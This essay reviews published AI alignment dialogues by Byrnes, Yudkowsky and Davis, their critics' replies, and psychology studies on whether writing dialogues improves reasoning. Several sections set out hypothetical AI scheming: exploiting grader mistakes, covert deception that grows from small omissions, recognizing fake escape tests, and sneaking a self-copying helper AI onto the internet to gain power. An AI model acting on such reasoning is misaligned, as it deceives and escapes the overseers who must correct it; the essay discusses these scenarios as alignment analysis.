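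In the most impressive moment, the Optimist notices that two of the boxes contradict each other. According to one, things come to seem good if they tend to come just before a reward, even if they don't always. According to the other, an AI that had tried everything available to it would end up wanting only reward. But if the first is right, such an AI should still like whatever usually came before its rewards.

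Neither belief holds as written. The first conflicts with *blocking*, an effect from animal psychology. Once an animal has learned that a light means food, it learns little about a tone that sounds together with the light, even though the tone comes just before the food every time.

Against the second belief, the Optimist imagines an AI that can earn the most reward by recharging its batteries under certain conditions. After trying everything, it does that. An observer can't tell whether it wants reward or just likes recharging, because it would act the same either way. The difference would show only if someone moved the AI to a new place where it could seize the reward directly, and the Pessimist has given no argument about what it would do there. Byrnes later added a warning footnote to each box.

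Byrnes had put these beliefs in boxes because he was confident of them. He had apparently held both without noticing the conflict, perhaps because each had been useful in a different argument. As the Optimist remarks, the first supports optimism and the second supports pessimism. Giving each belief to a different character forced Byrnes to compare the two. This is good evidence that writing both sides can expose errors, at least when the writer already holds the conflicting beliefs.

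### A third view of human feedback

By the eighth section, the characters keep repeating themselves because they are picturing different training setups. The Pessimist claims that every behaviorist reward compatible with building a powerful AI leads to scheming, so the Optimist insists on choosing the setup. From here on, the dialogue works a bit like builder/breaker. The Optimist proposes an AI that sends emails. After some emails, people pause the AI, read what it wrote, and deliver a score directly to its learning system, so that the AI never sees approval or disapproval coming.

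The Pessimist expects the AI to care about human approval anyway, and perhaps to force people to give that approval. The Pessimist's evidence is that when you try to imagine an AI with behaviorist rewards that wants to follow norms, you keep imagining one that doesn't want to get caught breaking them.

The Optimist says this is only a fact about human imagination. People follow norms either because they have made the norms their own or because they fear getting caught. The Pessimist has ruled out the first motive for this AI and so pictures the second, but an AI might have some motive that no human has.

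So the Pessimist makes the point again without relying on the intuition. The graders will sometimes miss violations. Training therefore rewards "follow norms" inconsistently and "follow norms unless we can get away with it" consistently. The Optimist can't see a way around that. The Pessimist concedes in turn that the intuition about getting caught was misleading, because the AI might avoid visible wrongdoing without ever thinking about whether anyone is watching. They then write down what they agree on:

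| The AI's attitude to human feedback | Where they began | Where they ended |
|---|---|---|
| It explicitly cares about getting approval | The Pessimist's view | Possible, but designers could avoid it |
| It cares implicitly, for example by disliking the kinds of cheating that people can see | Neither character's view | The best case, and still very bad |
| It doesn't care, or cares too little to matter | The Optimist's view | Implausible |

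Byrnes didn't hold the position in the middle row when he started. On that view, the danger is harder to spot than in the Pessimist's opening story, because the AI could behave deceptively without any explicit wish to deceive.

### "Motivated stopping"

The Pessimist wins with a new argument that, unlike the opening one, doesn't depend on the AI craving reward. Behaviorist rewards produce motives about visible behavior. Graders inevitably make mistakes, so the AI learns to do whatever scores well, including things its designers wouldn't want. A very effective way to score well is to sneak a helper AI onto the internet, where it can copy itself, gain power and eventually help the original, so the AI would do that given the opportunity.

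But the dialogue ends with the conclusion the Pessimist held from the start. Byrnes may have replaced a bad argument with a good one, or the Pessimist may have kept trying arguments until the Optimist ran out of answers. The last part gives some support to the second explanation, because the Optimist brings up a few more reasons for hope, admits to not having thought them through, and gives up each one fairly quickly.

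One of them comes from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the diamond puzzle. Someone cleaning your house breaks a valuable vase. You would rate them highest for telling you, lower for quietly sweeping up the pieces, and lower still for a clumsy cover-up. If they secretly replaced it with an identical vase, you'd never know, and you would give them top marks. Christiano argues that because partial dishonesty scores badly, small steps won't lead from honest behavior to successful deception.

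The Pessimist answers that small deceptions, such as leaving out something barely worth mentioning, often work too, and that these can grow. "Hmm, I guess I buy that," says the Optimist. The Optimist may be right to agree, but could have asked how often small deceptions succeed, or whether better graders would restore the gap. Earlier in the dialogue, the Optimist argued for several rounds about the smoker and the e-cigarettes.

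Byrnes seems to have noticed something like this. In the closing lines, the Optimist accuses the Pessimist of "motivated stopping", ending an inquiry as soon as it reaches a conclusion one likes. As a joke, Byrnes has the Pessimist look at the time and run off, so the charge goes unanswered.

### What real readers found

The dialogue takes about 46 minutes to read and had only one comment on LessWrong by late 2025, so the lack of response is little evidence either way about whether the argument was sound. A better test came in July 2025, when Byrnes published a later essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which is about a fifth as long. By then he knew his answer. Most of the essay consists of eight optimistic objections, each followed by his reply. The critic's objections appear as headings, and the critic never responds to the replies. At one point Byrnes scolds this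 "imaginary interlocutor" for missing the point.

Some of the objections came straight from the dialogue. The Optimist had suggested giving the AI fake opportunities to escape and punishing it for taking them, and the Pessimist had replied that it would only learn to recognize the fakes. In December 2025 Byrnes strengthened that reply with the example of a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect the prisoner to stay put.

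His answer to another objection fared worse. Christiano had written in 2022 that he was most hopeful about rewards that get smarter in parallel with the AI in training. Byrnes admitted that he didn't really know what Christiano meant, and guessed the idea was that AI assistants would help people catch sneaky behavior. He replied that the assistants wouldn't be perfect, so some sneaky behavior would still be rewarded, and that they would be scheming too.

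Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, attacked both in the comments. He argued that the assistants only have to be good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them, not perfect. He accused Byrnes of treating a hostile AI as magically perfect while assuming that every helpful one has flaws, and told him to "Pick an assumption and stick with it!" To avoid scheming assistants, Shah suggested, people could start with a human who isn't scheming, have that human help oversee the first AI, and use each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next.

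Byrnes conceded that Shah had a valid counterargument to what he'd written about the scheming assistants, though he said he doubted the step-by-step plan for other reasons. He rewrote the section the next day and again on July 30. In the new version, he grants that assistants might keep an AI from sliding very far from flattery toward serious manipulation, which weakens an argument he had made elsewhere in the essay. He kept his position on imperfection because he was arguing only about what the AI would *want*. A child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to outer space, and an adult who can easily prevent the trip can't prevent the child from wanting it.

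Shah also persuaded him to play down a minor argument about AI systems trained on short-term tasks. That argument showed only that things might go wrong. Another commenter, Jeremy Gillen, got him to fix a sentence that implied an AI must be able to form complicated preferences to be dangerous.

Another reader asked whether the argument also applies to rewards based on what happens inside the AI. An AI rewarded for an internal sign of sincerity, for example, might learn to fake it. This reader had read the long dialogue twice without thinking of the objection, and suggested that the tighter version may have prompted it. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his argument does apply to some such rewards, including a reward for curiosity.

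This objection concerns the question the characters had agreed to postpone. The Pessimist promised to return to it but never did, as the Optimist had predicted. Byrnes's imagined critic had identified the gap on the first page, and Byrnes, who wrote both characters, let the conversation move on. He also says the main weakness of the shorter essay is that it doesn't explain how the argument breaks down for such rewards.

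Another comment contains an argument the Optimist could have made instead of conceding a point too quickly. The Optimist had proposed penalizing the AI for doing anything very unlike its training. The Pessimist called this unacceptable because the penalty would also prevent new ideas, and the Optimist agreed in one line. The commenter, responding to the same claim in the essay, argued that the penalty should depend on how uncertain the AI is. Suppose the AI estimates the value of a new plan at 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and subtracts five standard deviations to be safe. The plan scores 10 − 15 = −5, and the AI leaves it alone. If a careful small experiment cuts the standard deviation to 1, the plan scores 10 − 5 = 5, and the AI can go ahead. This only works if the AI knows when to be uncertain, which may be exactly where a flawed reward fails.

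### One writer's report

The comparison between the imagined critic and the real ones is imperfect, because Shah's best objection was to a reply to Christiano's proposal, which Byrnes's characters had never argued over. (The Optimist had mentioned that graders might have some help from weak AI, but didn't develop the point.) So the objection doesn't show that the characters missed an error they had discussed. It does show that Byrnes, after 46 minutes' worth of arguing with himself, could still publish an answer to a proposal he didn't understand and have someone else find the flaw almost at once.

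The case also doesn't show that his conclusion is true, since nobody can yet train the kind of AI he is writing about. His claim had also become broader between February and July. In the dialogue, the Pessimist sets today's language models aside because of not having thought enough about them. The essay extends the argument to future language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and calls almost every reward in the literature "doomed". The readers' corrections changed several supporting arguments but not that claim.

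Byrnes had been unable to get started, but in writing the dialogue he produced a long argument, found a contradiction between two beliefs he was sure of, and reached a position he hadn't considered. He strongly recommends the method, but adds in a footnote that he means for "people exactly like me", since he seems to rely heavily on thinking by writing. He may not have needed the second character, because an ordinary essay or a page of notes for and against might have got him unstuck just as well. To find out, someone would have to give similar people the same question and ask only some of them to write the opponent's lines.

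## Do the critics in published alignment dialogues speak for real critics?

Byrnes's Optimist and Pessimist both spoke only for Byrnes, so nobody else could complain of being misrepresented. Most published alignment dialogues are expository, and their critic stands in for other people, sometimes by name. Those people can read the dialogue and reply, so readers can compare the invented critic with real ones.

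Authors vary widely in how much they let their critics achieve. Every critic objects, but better ones raise the objection that real opponents consider their best, and a few win a point that the author's own character has to accept. The critic almost never changes how an expository dialogue ends.

### A foundation with lines to speak

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, circulated a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the diamond puzzle with two others. Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain, how many examples it would need, and how much computation it would take to train. Then she worked out when falling prices would make that computation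 affordable. The method is called "biological anchors" because the estimates start from facts about brains and evolution. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was worthless and expected AI sooner. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue set between 1988 and 2020. A character called Eliezer argues with a series of forecasters, ending with one called OpenPhil.

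Eliezer argues that the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the computing power people have in year *t*, *H*(*t*), what they know by then about making minds, *K*(*t*), and the computing power they need given that knowledge, *R*(*K*). They can build AGI from the first year in which *H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)). Forecasters have good graphs of *H*, but nobody has a graph of *K*, and studying the brain gives at most one value of *R*, for evolution's way of building minds rather than ours. Eliezer points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

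Yudkowsky labels many of his characters as he goes ("Imaginary Moravec", "Actual Ray Kurzweil"), so readers can mostly tell whose words they are getting:

| Character | Source of the lines |
|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, a roboticist | Invented from Yudkowsky's reading of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* |
| Luke Muehlhauser | A paraphrase of his comment on a draft of the dialogue |
| Ray Kurzweil, a futurist | His forecast, and his answer to a question from Yudkowsky at a talk in about 2004 |
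| Somebody on the Internet | A calculation from about 2006 that Yudkowsky half remembers |
| OpenPhil | Invented from the 2020 report |
| Chris Humbali | Invented, partly after a conversation with one person |

Muehlhauser, the only critic in the cast who had read the dialogue, also raises the most awkward point for Yudkowsky, who wrote it. He brings up Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast of transcendent AI for 2020, attributing it to "a certain teenaged futurist."

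OpenPhil wins an argument against Eliezer once. Eliezer has been claiming both that the calculation gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive and that its median, 2050, is predictably too late. OpenPhil asks how both can be true. If Cotra's compute-heavy route would work, a route that needs less compute can only bring the date forward, so her figure is at least a soft upper bound. If her route might not work, the real date could be later than 2050 as well as earlier. Eliezer admits, "There's some justice to that, now that I've come to write out this part." He then separates the two claims, saying that the calculation is uninformative and that he expects AGI sooner for separate reasons.

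Yudkowsky apparently hadn't noticed the conflict until he wrote the objection down, much as Byrnes found that two of his own boxes conflicted. So an author who already knows how a dialogue will end can still learn something by writing it, although Eliezer's verdict on biological anchors stayed the same.

At another point Yudkowsky could not write OpenPhil's reply. The report assumes that better algorithms halve the cost of a fixed task every two or three years. Eliezer works out that fifteen years of this makes computing only about 50 times more productive. Someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the hardware should then be able to match any achievement of 2021, which he finds absurd. OpenPhil replies that its model fits the past very well. Eliezer asks how, and in place of an answer Yudkowsky has put a note: "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here." Eliezer then says he is unconvinced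 and argues against the missing reply for several paragraphs.

The note is more honest than an invented bad answer. But people at Open Philanthropy could have supplied the line, and commenters soon supplied part of it, including one who had data on chess programs. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. With modern hardware, they could have spent over 1,000 times less. By that measure hardware mattered more, which favors Cotra's emphasis on it. But the old programs couldn't reach the standard of 2015 even with far more computing power, which favors Eliezer.

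### What Open Philanthropy said back

Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy, answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). About half of his reply is quotations, because he has often seen people he respects misdescribe what they criticize.

His main complaint is that Yudkowsky has the OpenPhil character assume that people will almost certainly build AGI with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Cotra hadn't assumed this. She wrote that by the time one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody may well have taken that route or a cheaper one. If a new method comes along, AI arrives earlier than her model predicts, but the model still sets a rough limit on how late it arrives.

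Karnofsky rejected several other lines too. OpenPhil suggests that Moravec had been "motivatedly credulous" about his own forecast. Karnofsky thinks that forecast looks impressive for one made decades ahead, and would look better still if AGI came as early as Yudkowsky expected. OpenPhil also introduces its report as "Very Serious". Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had posted it on LessWrong as a draft for comment and had never pushed it as anything grander. (Alexander was less sure about this one. He observed in *Biological Anchors* that an "informal" document of 169 pages, likely to affect millions of dollars in funding, might strike some people as fairly formal.)

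Karnofsky also responded to the point about the brain's 20 watts, and his answer is much better than the one Yudkowsky gives his character Somebody. In the dialogue, Somebody simply agrees that a forecast based on power would be absurd. Karnofsky replied that such a forecast would interest him if AI systems kept improving as they used more power and were only now approaching the brain's consumption. He thinks computation meets similar conditions.

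But Karnofsky accepted that dramatically new approaches to AI were a distinct possibility, and that someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find nothing in the report to change their mind. He also found one place where the OpenPhil character makes Karnofsky's own argument, by asking whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Eliezer answers that the kind of network Cotra has in mind probably can't reach human intelligence at all. Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably can, given decades of further innovation. He regarded this as a fair subject for disagreement, but most of the dialogue is about other things.

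So Yudkowsky thought of his opponent's best objection but gave it two sentences. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out to him and still finds the method useful. OpenPhil never takes that position, although it would have been the hardest one for Eliezer to attack.

Yudkowsky's portrayal had some basis, however. In a passage that Karnofsky himself quotes, Cotra calls her result a "rough central estimate" because she thought the reasons it might be too late roughly balanced the reasons it might be too early. A reader could fairly take 2050 as her best guess, not just a limit.

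### Moravec and Humbali

Moravec may have had more reason to complain than Open Philanthropy. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his character predicts strong AI for about 2010, the first of the failed forecasts that the Eliezer character holds against OpenPhil. One commenter called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. In the passage the commenter quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. Others found that *Mind Children* predicts human equivalence in 40 years, which means 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument in the decade after that book, but the 40-year figure comes from the book. If the commenters are right, the forecast hadn't failed when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue.

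Chris Humbali, a different sort of critic, keeps asking Eliezer "what if you're wrong?" He says any self-doubt should move Eliezer toward OpenPhil's later date, because a wider spread of probability is humbler. Eliezer answers with a forecast that is more spread out than anything Humbali recommends. Its median is 50,000 years away, and under it the chance of AGI in the next thousand years is only about 1%. Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident.

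At the end, OpenPhil asks whether Yudkowsky thinks they argue like Humbali. "Good heavens, no!" says Eliezer, who explains that this is why Humbali is a separate character. He had recently met one effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to do good using evidence) who seemed to reason similarly. Humbali is therefore a weak man, and Yudkowsky openly says so. One reader still felt that the piece drew much of its force from having a stupid character to condescend to. Another found Eliezer persuasive but thought Yudkowsky had mischaracterized Open Philanthropy's model.

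The forecast itself is still unresolved. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, which favors Yudkowsky. He has since called his critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said that it had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. But the advances have come from large neural networks, and Eliezer suspected that a GPT model at Cotra's brain-like scale would stall at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have gone far beyond GPT-4, though they changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so they haven't tested exactly what he described. If transformative AI arrives long before 2052, that will count against Cotra's figure as a central estimate but not as an upper bound.

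### Doomimir and Simplicia

Zack M. Davis gave the characters in his dialogues comic names instead of real ones. Doomimir expects AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia keeps asking why the good behavior of today's language models counts for so little. Their first dialogue, "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes", came out in October 2023, and two more followed by June 2024.

In the second, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024), Doomimir compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk without being drunk. Simplicia says that if the model has goals of its own, some test ought to reveal them. Doomimir replies that a safe test wouldn't, and gives the example of a con man who repays a $5 loan only because he hopes you will lend him more. An honest borrower would repay it too, so the repayment doesn't help you tell them apart.

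Simplicia's best argument is about mistakes in training. Doomimir has said that human raters will make errors and an AI will learn to exploit them. She replies that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong or random labels for every correct one, as long as the right label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. If the twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two labels, and the correct label brings the right digit's total to three. She asks why bad ratings shouldn't likewise make an AI a little worse instead of deadly.

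A good reply to this is that human raters who all fall for the same trick make the same error, so the wrong label is the most common one for the cases that fool them. Doomimir instead says only that what works for arithmetic, another of Simplicia's examples, is "definitely, definitely not" going to work for goodness. Simplicia asks for empirical evidence, and he is about to give some when the mailman rings the doorbell and the dialogue ends.

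Davis lets both characters make serious arguments and declares no winner, but readers still didn't feel fairly represented. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the first dialogue wrote that both sides felt partly like strawmen, but found it helpful for seeing the contrast between two views the moderator often sympathized with. One reader complained that Simplicia missed the main source of the disagreement, and that Doomimir laughed, crowed and raged but never explained why it matters whether an AI knows it is in training. Doomimir does touch on this in the second dialogue. The moderator who promoted the third dialogue found Doomimir a bit unfair to people who share Doomimir's outlook, including the moderator, but thought a single author could keep the two sides from talking past each other as real debaters do.

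Davis corrected the first dialogue after a more specific complaint. Doomimir had used the phrase "capabilities generalize further than alignment" in a line about language models that repeat themselves. The phrase means roughly that an AI's skills carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. A reader who had thought Davis would fail an ITT for one of his two sides offered to bet that neither Yudkowsky nor his colleague Nate Soares would bring it up in that context. Davis agreed that his wording had wrongly attributed the line's point to Yudkowsky, and deleted the phrase. He kept the rest of the line because he thought the point was legitimate.

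Someone in the same thread asked where to find a clear explanation of the idea, and the reader who had objected couldn't name one likely to change the questioner's mind. This may explain how Davis went wrong, since an outsider writing dialogue for people has little to work with besides their slogan if they haven't explained the reasoning behind it.

### Two robots on the way to Earth

Yudkowsky used invented opponents again in "On Fleshling Safety" (October 2025), a 23,000-word piece he describes as nonfiction in a fictional frame. In it, a robot named Trapaucius once seeded a planet with self-copying chemicals. When he checked on it 20,000 years ago, the chemicals had evolved into humans with bows and arrows, whom he calls fleshlings. His friend Klurl thinks they might be dangerous by now, and the two argue about it as they travel to the planet.

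Trapaucius is sure that fleshlings can't have built nuclear weapons, because their hands are too weak to spin a centrifuge, they die before they could learn all the necessary skills, and they can't multiply 64-bit numbers. Klurl answers that they could build machines and divide up the work. Trapaucius then reveals that fleshling brains run ten million times slower than a robot's. Klurl calculates that in twenty thousand years, or about 630 billion seconds, a brain managing perhaps 100 steps a second still has time for about 60 trillion steps of thought, one after another, which he thinks is plenty.

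Their longer dispute is about motives. Trapaucius expects the fleshlings to let him correct their values once he proves that he created them. He considers this the simplest and most natural way for any mind to think. Klurl replies that the process that shaped the fleshlings rules out many kinds of mind but isn't nearly selective enough to leave only obedient ones. In this allegory, the fleshlings stand for AI systems and the robots for the people who train them.

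Readers objected that Trapaucius doesn't argue as real optimists do. According to one reader, people who trust a present-day AI model claim that its training successfully aimed it at following instructions, an idea it had already picked up from human writing, and that this works well enough for their purposes, not that obedience comes naturally to minds in general. Trapaucius never defends their claim.

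The same reader noticed that Trapaucius passes up a good reply. Trapaucius says that by Klurl's logic, planets might obey any of a million laws and fly off into space. Klurl replies that planets follow one exact law, while fleshlings don't obey anyone so precisely. The reader pointed out that planets don't exactly follow Newton's law either, since Einstein's theory fits them better, yet Newton's was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Perhaps an AI's obedience could be approximate in the same harmless way. The reader conceded that Klurl could have found further differences between planets and minds, but Yudkowsky didn't make him look for any.

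Another reader called the story a misuse of the format and wrote a parody in which Twoicus worries that a random-number machine will produce 8,888,888,888. Oneicus gives increasingly silly reasons why it won't. Twoicus refutes each one without ever having a reason to expect that number, and then it comes up. The reader thought that Klurl's examples likewise match human history by coincidence, because Yudkowsky picked them, and that other readers will mistake the match for good judgment.

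A third reader defended the story, arguing that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius shouldn't rule things out, which doesn't require Klurl to predict them. The reader added that if Yudkowsky had invented the counterexamples, people could have doubted they were possible. The defense seems right about what Klurl claims, but someone who repeatedly sees him proved right will probably finish the story trusting his side more than his arguments justify.

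When someone wondered whom the story was for, Yudkowsky defended it by saying that a number of effective altruists still believe that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives its trainers want. He didn't expect to rescue the main proponents of this view, but thought he might rescue people who listen to them.

### Clearing up one confusion

On this defense, the critic only has to share a particular confusion with some readers, not represent every opponent. The defense fits "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) very well. Yudkowsky set this dialogue in a world that has rockets but lacks Newton's physics. Beth studies how a cannonball could circle a perfectly round, airless Earth. Alfonso, the critic, can't see what this has to do with steering a real rocket to the Moon. Beth explains that nobody yet understands even the simple case.

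Beth's work represents the mathematical research on idealized agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Many people had wondered what that research had to do with real AI, and Alfonso doesn't need to be a formidable critic to ask their question. The dialogue doesn't fully answer opponents who think that engineers will be able to correct AI systems as they go along, or that rockets are a poor comparison. But it won't mislead readers about what a particular opponent believes.

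The defense also applies to Humbali, since Yudkowsky says plainly whom Humbali does and doesn't represent, but it applies only in part to Trapaucius. Some people may well think that anything one trains naturally becomes obedient, and the story gives them reasons to reconsider. But it gives no reason to think that a particular training method will fail, because Trapaucius never argues for one. The argument therefore doesn't support treating Klurl's victory as evidence about today's AI models.

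It fails for OpenPhil. Readers can't tell which of the character's beliefs the foundation holds, and they may assume from the name that it holds all of them. Yudkowsky could fairly refute the idea that deep learning is the only way to reach AGI, since some people believe it. But by giving the line to OpenPhil, he also made a factual claim about an organization, and Karnofsky could show from Cotra's text that the claim was wrong.

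## Does writing both sides improve reasoning?

Byrnes's self-dialogue got him unstuck, but an ordinary essay might have done the same. The closest test of this is a psychology study, *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (Zavala and Kuhn, 2017). It compared 30 undergraduates who wrote a dialogue about who should be mayor of a troubled city with 30 who wrote an essay on the same question.

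### Chuck, Doug and the mayor

Every student got the same information sheet about a city and two candidates. The city's problems are high housing costs, teen crime, traffic, school dropout and unemployment. One candidate, Ana Cruz, makes seven promises, including lower rents, job training and a curfew for teenagers. The other, Maria Diaz, makes six, including more housing, better public transportation and a new stadium. Half the students, chosen with a random-number generator, wrote an argument between two TV commentators, Chuck and Doug, who disagree about which candidate is better. The other half wrote an essay on the merits of both candidates.

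Then all 60 wrote a script for a two-minute TV appearance supporting the candidate they preferred. The scripts are a better test than the dialogues and essays because everyone had the same task. An argument between Chuck and Doug will contain more back-and-forth than an essay even if the writer has learned nothing from it.

Zavala and Kuhn searched the dialogues and essays for integrative comparisons, which are statements that use several of the promises to compare the candidates. In one example, a student argues that cutting rents won't change anything, whereas Diaz's new housing and stadium will together create jobs and bring rents down. Twenty-five of the 30 dialogues contained at least one such comparison, as did 9 of the 30 essays. The dialogues were also longer, with about nine separate ideas each compared with seven in the essays, so their writers had more chances to make one. But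 criticisms of a single promise were not significantly more common in the dialogues, and the main difference was that their writers compared the two platforms more often.

A coder could count the remark about the stadium without deciding whether stadiums lower rents. The experiment therefore measured breadth, or how much a writer took into account, and a bad comparison counted as much as a good one.

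In the TV scripts, 60% of the essay writers made at least one claim with nothing to support it, against 20% of the dialogue writers. One student from the essay group praised Cruz as reliable, trustworthy and organized without mentioning anything she had promised. A student from the dialogue group quoted Diaz's promise to improve health care and asked, "Improve how?" (Zavala and Kuhn picked these examples, so they presumably show the contrast at its clearest.)

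### How large was the effect?

The dialogue writers mentioned an average of 3.53 promises per script, about 1.6 times the essay writers' 2.27, in scripts of about the same length. The odds ratios that Zavala and Kuhn give make the difference between the groups look much larger. The odds of mentioning one of a candidate's promises were about 26 times higher in the dialogue group than in the essay group, and the odds of criticizing one were about 40 times higher. All five of the published ratios lie between 24 and 40.

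The ratios are so large because Zavala and Kuhn measured everything relative to unsupported claims. Essay writers made an average of 1.07 of those and dialogue writers 0.20. So for every unsupported claim, the essay writers mentioned 2.27 ÷ 1.07, or about 2.1, promises, and the dialogue writers mentioned 3.53 ÷ 0.20, or about 17.7. The second figure is about eight times the first. (The published ratio is higher still, probably because the statistical model estimates the effect on an individual writer, and the writers differed a lot.)

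An average of 0.20 unsupported claims across 30 people is six claims in total. If a coder had judged six more statements to be unsupported, the eightfold difference would have shrunk to about fourfold. The other four ratios would have shrunk too, since they all depend on the same six claims. The five ratios are better read as one finding, that students who had written a dialogue made fewer unsupported claims, along with a modest rise in how many promises and problems they mentioned.

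### The same students, coded differently

Even that finding depends on how one codes the scripts. Zavala's doctoral dissertation, *How Construction of a Dialog Influences Argumentive Writing and Epistemological Understanding* (2016), evidently analyzed the same 60 students a year earlier. The dialogues and essays differed much as they do in the article. But in the scripts, she found that "the effect of the dialog largely disappeared", and both groups mostly argued for their own candidate. Ten students in each group made an integrative comparison. Sixteen dialogue writers and eleven essay writers mentioned the rival candidate's promises, a difference that could easily be chance.

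For the dissertation, Zavala gave students credit only for linking a promise to one of the city's problems, and she put claims without such a link in a separate category. Thirteen dialogue writers and sixteen essay writers made at least one of these unlinked claims. For the article, she and Kuhn counted mentions of promises and mentions of problems separately, and classed a claim as unsupported if it had no support of any form. Six dialogue writers and eighteen essay writers made at least one unsupported claim.

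Either way of coding is reasonable. But Zavala and Kuhn submitted the article in August 2016, about three months after Columbia published the dissertation, so they had presumably seen the first result before they settled on the second method. Analyzing the same scripts twice gives two chances to find an effect, and the article doesn't cite the dissertation. The safest conclusion is that an hour with Chuck and Doug made students somewhat less likely to praise a candidate without giving a reason, and did little to make them consider the other candidate once they were arguing for their own.

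Zavala thought one hour might be too short. In an earlier, unpublished pilot study, she had 62 middle-school pupils write dialogues and 27 write essays, all of them already in a long course on argument. In a later task, the pupils who had written dialogues made more comparisons and fewer unsupported claims, and 63% of them tried to weaken the other side's case at least once, compared with 48% of those who had written essays. Alignment theorists have had far more practice at arguing than the undergraduates, so the pilot may be a better guide to them, though it is reported less thoroughly than the undergraduate study.

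### What else could explain the difference?

Zavala and Kuhn told the dialogue group to produce "the most well argued debate you can construct" between two evenly matched experts. They asked the essay group only to consider the merits of each candidate. This difference in instructions may have mattered more than the dialogue form. In the dissertation, Zavala describes an experiment by Nussbaum and Kardash (2005) in which undergraduates whose instructions called for counterarguments and rebuttals put more of them into their essays. A fairer comparison would ask essay writers to state the best case for each candidate and answer it. If they did as well as the dialogue writers, a theorist could get the same benefit from an essay that states the strongest objections and answers them.

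The groups also differed somewhat before they started. Eight of the dialogue writers had debated or taken a course in argument, compared with three of the essay writers. Sixteen dialogue writers and nine essay writers were in their final year. None of the differences that Zavala checked was statistically significant, and she found no sign that students with this experience did better, although eleven people are too few to show much. Because the students weren't tested beforehand, nobody can subtract the effect of these differences from the result.

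Zavala coded most of the dialogues and essays herself, and she could tell which was which. She and a second coder had agreed on 91% of classifications, but according to the dissertation, that figure comes from an earlier cohort's work.

For a theorist, the biggest limitation is that the students had no stake in the answer. They had never heard of Cruz or Diaz, so they had little reason to show *myside bias*, the tendency to find and accept arguments for what one already believes more readily than arguments against it. Many alignment theorists, by contrast, have publicly defended their views for years before writing a dialogue. The experiment shows that people can argue evenly between two strangers, but not that they would be as fair to an opponent of their own theory.

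### The war between North and South Livia

Zavala also read each student two accounts of a fictional war, one by a historian from each country. The North Livian thinks his side would have won if the fighting had gone on, and the South Livian thinks his side's victory was assured. She then asked whether both could be right and whether anyone could be certain of what happened. Eight of the essay writers and none of the dialogue writers gave mainly *absolutist* answers, which treat knowledge as facts that one can establish with certainty. The other students either saw the accounts as matters of opinion or thought one could weigh them against the evidence.

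This is the most striking result of the experiment. If the same eight students would have been absolutists whatever they wrote, the chance of random assignment putting all eight in the essay group is about 1 in 440. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even though the absolutists had lower grades than the other students and the essay group's grades were already slightly lower. A bigger worry is that Zavala asked the questions aloud herself and presumably knew who had written what.

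In the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical Thinking*, Zavala said the task "appeared to have a strong effect" on students' understanding of knowledge. She and Kuhn were more careful in the article, saying they couldn't tell whether any change would last. They think writing a dialogue reminded students that two conflicting claims can both have reasonable support. Zavala adds in the dissertation that finding out what the essay does would require a third group that wrote neither a dialogue nor an essay. Writing an essay might have made students more absolutist than they were before.

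Being reminded that intelligent people disagree about unsettled questions could help an alignment theorist who has come to regard every opponent as confused, though few theorists need the reminder. It won't help anyone work out which side is right.

### Watching an argument instead of writing one

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication. Kuhn has since studied people who watch others argue. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, recruited 70 adults in parks and outside coffee shops and showed each of them one of two videos about illegal immigration. The same two actors, Ben and Sam, presented the same ideas in both videos, arguing with each other in one and speaking separately in the other. Each viewer then explained what should happen to people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally as children. Nearly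 everyone wanted to let them stay, so the researchers interviewed only people on that side. They also interviewed two groups who had seen no video.

| What people said | No video (two groups) | Separate speeches | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 97 and 98 words | 138 words | 186 words |
| Discussed both staying and leaving | 4% and 25% | 29% | 46% |
| Set opposing reasons against each other, as with "but" or "however" | 4% in both | 6% | 20% |
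| Commented on the decision itself, for example by calling it complicated | 19% and 33% | 26% | 54% |

Since the ideas were nearly identical, putting each one next to its reply seems to have helped. This gives a theorist some reason to write a dialogue instead of separate lists of arguments for and against. But the viewers may partly have been copying what they saw. Ben and Sam acknowledged points of agreement, discussed exactly what they were debating and looked for a solution, and the researchers then counted similar things in the viewers' answers.

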